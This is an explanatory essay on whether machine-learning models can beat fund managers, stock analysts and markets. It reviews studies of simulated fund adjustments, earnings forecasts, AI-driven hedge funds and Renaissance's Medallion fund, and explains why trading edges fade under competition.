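### Adjusting 3,300 funds with hindsight

Ed deHaan, Chanseok Lee, Miao Liu and Suzie Noh (2025) tested how much better managers could have done with information that was already public. They built a model and let it adjust the holdings of about 3,300 American mutual funds from 1990 to 2020. The model was a random forest, not a deep network, so the result is evidence about learning from outcomes in general. Walsh (2025), in *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*, and CXO Advisory's *“Hire” an AI Analyst?* (2025) describe the method:

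1. Every year, the researchers trained the model on all the data since 1980. It had 170 inputs, including interest rates, credit ratings and the tone of companies' earnings calls.
2. Every quarter, the model sorted shares into ten groups by how well it expected them to do.
3. Where it expected one of a fund's shares to do badly, it swapped it for a similar share with better prospects. It sold the worst holdings and put the money in an index fund.
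4. At the end of the quarter, the researchers recorded the gain and reset the portfolio to what the manager really held.

The managers earned an average alpha of $2.8 million a quarter per fund. The model's changes added another $17.1 million, and the model beat 93% of the managers over their funds' lifetimes.

Many managers lose to an index fund, which makes the 93% less remarkable. The $17.1 million is better evidence. An index fund's alpha is roughly zero, so swapping a share for an index fund adds alpha only if the model has correctly picked a bad share to sell.

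McKenna (2025), in *This Stanford professor built a ‘Terminator’ AI fund manager that crushed 93%*, reports that the model improved most portfolios by making them less risky. When the researchers let it choose whole portfolios, it put an average of 42% of the money into index funds.

The model's most useful inputs were simple ones such as company size and trading volume, and like Gu's network, it gained mainly by combining them in complicated ways. deHaan calls this "information hiding in plain sight" and thinks an investment firm could have found it before AI by hiring enough analysts, but at great expense.

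deHaan also describes the study as a thought experiment. No manager could have run this model in 1990, because Leo Breiman didn't publish the random forest method until 2001. The researchers also knew from later work which kinds of information tend to predict returns.

The simulation also gives the model to one fund at a time and assumes everyone else trades as they did in reality. If all 3,300 funds had used it, they would often have wanted to make the same trades, and prices would have moved before most of them could trade. Noh says that if every investor used the tool, "much of the advantage would go away."

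### A model against stock analysts

Analysts at brokerage firms publish target prices, which are forecasts of a share's future price. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) built a model to compete with them, combining five methods that included a random forest and an LSTM. Whenever an analyst forecast a company's year-end share price, the model made its own forecast from information that was public just before the analyst's. Its inputs included company accounts, the text of official filings and economic statistics, but not analysts' forecasts. The researchers trained the model each time on the previous five years of data.

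From 2001 to 2016, the model was closer than the analyst in 53.7% of cases. An ordinary linear regression was closer in only 19.3%.

The researchers also simulated a portfolio that bought shares when the model's target was higher than the median analyst's and shorted them when it was lower. The portfolio had an alpha of 0.84% to 0.92% a month, so the model's disagreements with analysts contained some information that prices didn't yet reflect.

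Analysts did better than the model on small companies, thinly traded shares and companies whose value lies mostly in intangible assets, such as patents and brands. Understanding these companies takes knowledge that isn't all in the filings. Analysts were also more likely to beat the model when an industry was in distress, which happens too rarely to give a model many examples to learn from. The model did better when there was a lot of public information.

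When Cao and colleagues added the analysts' forecasts to the model's inputs, the model beat 57.3% of those forecasts. The combined model also did better than the original every year.

Averaging a forecast with a less accurate one can improve it if their errors differ enough. Suppose the model is typically wrong by $10 and an analyst by $11, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The average of the two forecasts is typically wrong by about $9.10, which is better than either.

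The combined forecaster is still a model, so its success doesn't prove that an analyst would use the model's forecasts well. Cao and colleagues looked for evidence on this by studying what happened when new data became available that analysts need machine learning to use, such as satellite images of shops' car parks. After such data became available for a company, the analysts who covered it improved relative to the model, mostly at brokerages that had hired AI specialists. The model's overall advantage over analysts also shrank over time.

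### Predicting what managers will do

*Mimicking Finance* (Cohen, Lu and Nguyen, 2026) shows that a network can learn to predict whether a fund manager will buy, sell or hold each share in the next quarter, using the manager's past trades and data on the fund, the company and the economy. The training labels are human because they record what managers decided, not whether the decisions made money.

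The network was right 71% of the time on American equity funds from 1990 to 2023. Reuter (2025), in *Discussion of Mimicking Finance*, identifies it as an LSTM and reports a dataset of 5.4 million observations from 1,706 funds.

If managers leave most of their holdings alone, a model that always predicts "hold" would also score well. Cohen and colleagues report that the network did significantly better than always giving the most common answer. With 5.4 million observations, though, even a tiny improvement would be statistically significant. Reuter also asks in slides how much of the accuracy comes from quarters without a trade.

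Managers were easier to predict if they had been in the job longer or ran several funds. They were harder to predict if they had more of their own money in the fund or faced more competition.

The least predictable managers also had the highest returns, beating the most predictable by 0.79 percentage points over the year after the trades. The difference was larger between individual shares. Shares in which managers' trades were hardest to predict later beat those with the easiest-to-predict trades by 4.24 percentage points a year.

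A network that copied managers would therefore copy their routine trades and miss their best-performing ones. By contrast, models that copied Goldberg's psychologists and the New York judges usually did better than the people they copied.

Reuter doubts that unpredictable trades are necessarily skilful. If investors withdraw their money, a manager has to sell shares even at a bad time, and those sales may be both predictable and costly. A manager who drifts into a different style becomes harder to predict, and may earn more just because that style did well. Cohen and colleagues say that adjusting for known risks hardly changes their results, which weakens the second objection. Advisor Perspectives (2026) points out that random trading can't explain the extra returns, because random trades would be unpredictable without earning more.

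Another approach is to train a model to pick the managers. DeMiguel and colleagues reported in 2023 that a portfolio of mutual funds chosen by machine learning had an alpha of 2.4% a year after costs. According to IFA, an investment adviser that recommends index funds, six other researchers found a one-character mistake in the code that gave the model a month's returns before it chose the funds for that month. Correcting this look-ahead bias cut the alpha by about 1.4 percentage points, and what remained could easily have been luck.

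In June 2026 the original team accepted the correction but reported that three changes to the method made the alpha significant again. They made these changes after the first version failed on the same data, so the new result needs to be tested on unused data.

### Forecasting earnings

Companies listed on American exchanges report their results every three months, and their share prices often jump if the figures differ from what investors expected. *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) describes *Fortune* magazine's test of Samaya, a startup that forecasts these figures. Samaya predicted either revenue or earnings per share for 50 large companies, at least a day before each one reported. *Fortune* compared Samaya's forecasts with the consensus, the average of analysts' forecasts.

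Samaya was closer than the analysts' consensus for 40 of the 50 companies. It predicted revenue of $2.30 billion for the software company Palantir, and the analysts predicted $2.18 billion. The actual figure was $2.31 billion. Its most notable miss was the restaurant company Yum Brands, which earned $1.56 a share. Samaya had forecast $1.42 and the analysts $1.49.

Someone flipping coins would win at least 40 of 50 comparisons about once in 84,000 tries. But the consensus is usually too low, a known bias that makes it easier to beat than the coin-flip odds suggest. Companies like to announce results above the consensus, and about three-quarters of large American companies report earnings above it in a typical quarter. (Revenue beats it somewhat less often.) Adding a tiny amount to every consensus earnings forecast would therefore make it more accurate about three-quarters of the time, or for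 37 or 38 companies out of 50.

Samaya's 40 wins are not clearly better than that. But Roberts says that Samaya won most of its comparisons by a considerable margin, which the simple rule couldn't do. Samaya also correctly predicted that Verizon's revenue would fall below the consensus. Comparing Samaya with a bias-corrected consensus over several quarters would show how much its model adds.

*Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) found a smaller advantage for a random forest, whose earnings forecasts had slightly smaller errors on average than human analysts' forecasts. The researchers warn that look-ahead bias may have helped the model.

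Earnings are much easier to forecast than share prices. When Samaya made its forecasts in late October and early November, most of the companies' financial quarters had already ended, so the model only had to estimate results that those companies hadn't published yet. A company's earnings also tend to be similar from one quarter to the next, and many companies tell investors roughly what to expect.

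To predict how the share price will react, a forecaster also needs to know what investors already expect. Roughly,

price reaction ∝ actual earnings − earnings that the price already assumed

For the delivery company UPS, the analysts' consensus was $1.62 a share, Samaya forecast $1.65 and the actual figure was $1.67. If investors had privately expected $1.70, the shares could have fallen even though UPS beat the consensus and Samaya's forecast was closer than the analysts'.

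A forecaster who knew more than the market could profit from it quickly. Huang and You (2026) explain that an investor with private information about next quarter's earnings can buy shortly before the announcement with relatively little risk, whereas a two-year forecast leaves plenty of time for other events to move the price. But *Fortune*'s test compared Samaya with analysts, which is the expert standard, and provides little evidence about the market standard.

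### AI-driven hedge funds

Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, studied AI-driven funds using a database of 7,896 American hedge funds from 2005 to 2024, according to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026). They counted a fund as AI-driven only if its strategy description explicitly mentioned AI techniques for making predictions and trading signals.

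Before 2017, AI-driven funds beat other hedge funds by about 0.5 percentage points a month, or roughly 6% a year. After that, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The results are consistent with the monthly advantage shrinking steadily by about 0.06 points a year. At that rate, a 0.5-point advantage would disappear in about eight years. Funds that had adopted AI early also lost their advantage, so the decline wasn't caused by weak newcomers lowering the average.

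Bollen, Joenväärä and Kauppila note that hedge funds as a whole performed substantially worse after the financial crisis of 2008–2009. The AI-driven funds lost their lead over other hedge funds even though those funds were doing worse than before.

The firms that run AI-driven funds might be better at investing than other firms. To test this, Chen, Sialm and Xu compared each AI-driven fund with funds at the same firm that didn't use AI. The AI-driven funds earned about 0.35 percentage points a month more. This comparison controls for differences between firms, but a firm could still have given its AI fund the best staff.

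The study provides less evidence about picking shares than its title suggests, because most AI-driven funds were macro funds, which bet on broad movements in markets such as currencies and bonds, using investments that are easy to trade. AI-driven funds made up only 2.7% of the hedge funds in the data in 2023 and managed about $12 billion in 2024. With so few funds, the study could have missed a modest advantage since 2017.

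The labels are another weakness because they depend on what funds choose to say. A fund that uses AI without mentioning it counts as an ordinary fund. If many did so after 2017, the gap between the two groups would shrink even if AI worked as well as before. Other funds exaggerate their use of AI. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged two investment advisers with making false claims about theirs, and they paid a combined $400,000 to settle.

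Careful readings of the same text can lead to different conclusions about whether a firm uses AI. *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement* (2026) used a second language model to check 365 labels based on advisers' brochures, and the model's answers matched the original labels only 68% of the time.

In *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance* (2025), Hu, Rohrer and Zhang assessed funds by their holdings rather than by how the funds described themselves. They trained a deep network to rank American shares using Gu's inputs plus the text of company filings, news and earnings calls. For each of 5,024 mutual funds, they then measured how closely the fund's departures from its benchmark index matched the network's rankings. From 2002 to 2022, the tenth of funds with the closest match beat the tenth with the weakest match by 2.4% to 3.0% a year after adjusting for risk.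 The relationship was stronger after 2010, whereas the hedge funds' advantage faded.

These results can be reconciled. The bottom tenth of mutual funds bet against the network's rankings with more than a third of their portfolios, so their poor performance could explain part of the gap. A fund could also hold the right shares without using machine learning. Hu and colleagues found that funds from firms with more AI specialists tended to follow the rankings more closely. But once they accounted for a fund's holdings, the number of specialists no longer helped predict its performance.

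In research summarised by Alpha Architect (2024), mutual funds that say they are run by AI beat funds run by people, but mainly because they traded less. The AI funds saved on trading costs by replacing only 31% of their holdings a year, compared with 72% for the human-run funds. After adjusting for risk, the AI funds' returns were not significantly better than the market's.

Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, may be giving some hedge funds an advantage. *Generative AI and Asset Management* reports that hedge funds that adopted it earned 2% to 4% a year more than those that didn't. ChatGPT came out only in late 2022, so it is too early to tell whether this will last.

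### Renaissance's Medallion fund

The strongest counterexample to this fading is Medallion, a fund run by the American company Renaissance Technologies. Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market* puts its average return from 1988 to 2018 at about 66% a year before fees and 39% after them. The yearly returns before fees had a standard deviation of about 32%, so the ratio of average return to standard deviation was about 2. Luck can't explain this record, because by the earlier table a ratio of 2 takes about two years to prove, and Medallion kept it up for three decades.

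The mathematician Jim Simons founded Renaissance and mostly hired scientists without experience in finance. Two of them, Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, came from IBM, where they had worked on speech recognition and translation using statistical patterns learned from data. Zuckerman describes a system that looks for faint patterns in prices, makes a huge number of short-term trades and uses borrowed money to increase returns.

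Mercer reportedly told a friend that the fund was right on about 50.75% of its trades. For a trader who makes equal-sized bets, that accuracy corresponds to a skill of 0.015. By Grinold's rule, a trader with that skill would need about 18,000 independent bets a year, or 70 every trading day, to reach an information ratio of 2. At that rate, it would take about two years, or 35,000 independent trades, to distinguish this accuracy from chance.

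Outsiders don't know which patterns Medallion trades on or what models it uses now, because the company's staff sign strict confidentiality agreements. The fund may well use deep learning today, but it was already making extraordinary profits in the 1990s, when deep networks weren't practical. Medallion is therefore good evidence that models can learn to beat the market from past prices, but weak evidence about deep learning in particular.

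Renaissance's Medallion fund is closed to almost everyone except the company's current and former employees. Renaissance limits the fund to roughly $10 billion and pays out the profits, because larger trades would move prices too much. The company's funds for outside investors trade more slowly, hold more money and have performed much worse. In 2020 Medallion reportedly gained 76%, while the largest of these funds lost about a fifth of its value.

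Medallion doesn't need to attract investors, so it has no reason to report its results to a hedge fund database. Averages such as Chen, Sialm and Xu's may therefore leave out the most successful funds.

### Why trading edges fade

A forecast of a share price loses value as more people trade on it, because their trades move the price. Suppose a model finds that a share is worth d more than its current price, and that every share anyone buys raises the price by k. If n traders have the same model and each buys q shares, each of them makes

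q × (d − k × n × q)

Each trader wants to buy more while a gap remains, but buying shrinks the gap. If each buys the most profitable amount given what the others buy, the remaining gap is d/(n + 1). The table shows the results if a trader would make $100 million a year as the only one with the model.

| Traders with the model | Gap remaining | Profit for each | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $100 million | $100 million |
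| 3 | 25% | $25 million | $75 million |
| 9 | 10% | $4 million | $36 million |
| 19 | 5% | $1 million | $19 million |

This is why deHaan's team expects its simulated profits to shrink. The model is equally accurate in every row, but when it has nine users, each makes a twenty-fifth of what a single user would make.

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) why prices never fully reflect all available information. If they did, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so nobody would do any, and prices would have no way to reflect what research finds. Prices must therefore stay wrong by enough for investors to recover what they spend on research.

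In the table, suppose building and running the model costs $4 million a year. Nine firms can use it and just cover their costs, but if a tenth joined, all of them would lose money. If cheaper AI reduces the cost to $1 million, more firms join until there are 19. The price is then closer to the share's true value, but each firm still only covers its costs. An early user can make a lot of money until the others join.

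The $17.1 million a quarter in deHaan's study fits this theory if using public information properly was very expensive for most of those 30 years. That amount was nearly five times the average fund's $3.6 million in fees, so a manager would have needed much higher fees to pay for research that expensive. As computing gets cheaper, less of this money should be left to earn.

Better analysis of public data can also make private research less valuable. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) considers a forecaster who has studied the public data and is still uncertain about a company's value, with variance P. The forecaster then receives an independent private clue whose noise has variance v. In the best forecast, the weight on the clue is

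P / (P + v)

If P and v are both 4, the weight is 0.5, and the clue reduces the forecaster's uncertainty from 4 to 2. If AI has already used the public data to cut P to 1, the weight falls to 0.2, and the clue reduces the uncertainty only from 1 to 0.8, a tenth of the earlier reduction. An investor who used to visit factories or interview customers might decide this is no longer worth the effort.

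In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 characteristics that earlier studies had found to predict share returns. Compared with the years each study covered, average returns from trading on them were 26% lower between the end of the study's data and its publication, and 58% lower after publication.

Few traders could have read a study before it came out, so the first drop probably comes mostly from overfitting and luck in the original results. The further drop of 32 percentage points is an inexact estimate of how much returns fall when traders learn about a pattern, because trading also became cheaper over these decades. The returns didn't fall to zero, and they fell less among shares that are costly to trade, as we would expect from Grossman and Stiglitz's argument.

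Competition explains the decline of AI-driven hedge funds less well. If these funds had all crowded into the same trades, their returns should have moved together. Chen, Sialm and Xu found that the returns of pairs of AI-driven funds had an average correlation of only 0.021, compared with 0.124 for pairs of other funds with a similar type of strategy. The AI-driven funds may instead have been competing with ordinary funds that traded on the same patterns, or their early advantage may have been partly luck. The correlation finding is also uncertain, because an earlier version of the paper, *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (2025), reported that AI-driven funds moved together more than other funds.

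Medallion may have lasted because it avoids the conditions that make a trading advantage fade. It publishes nothing, its staff have good reason to stay, and it keeps its trades small enough that much of the price gap they exploit remains. Its researchers also keep looking for new patterns to replace those that stop working.

Traders who learn a pattern in prices shrink it towards zero by trading on it, so a network trained on old prices may learn the pattern accurately after most of it has gone. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, because a hurricane doesn't change course when people board up their windows or leave town.
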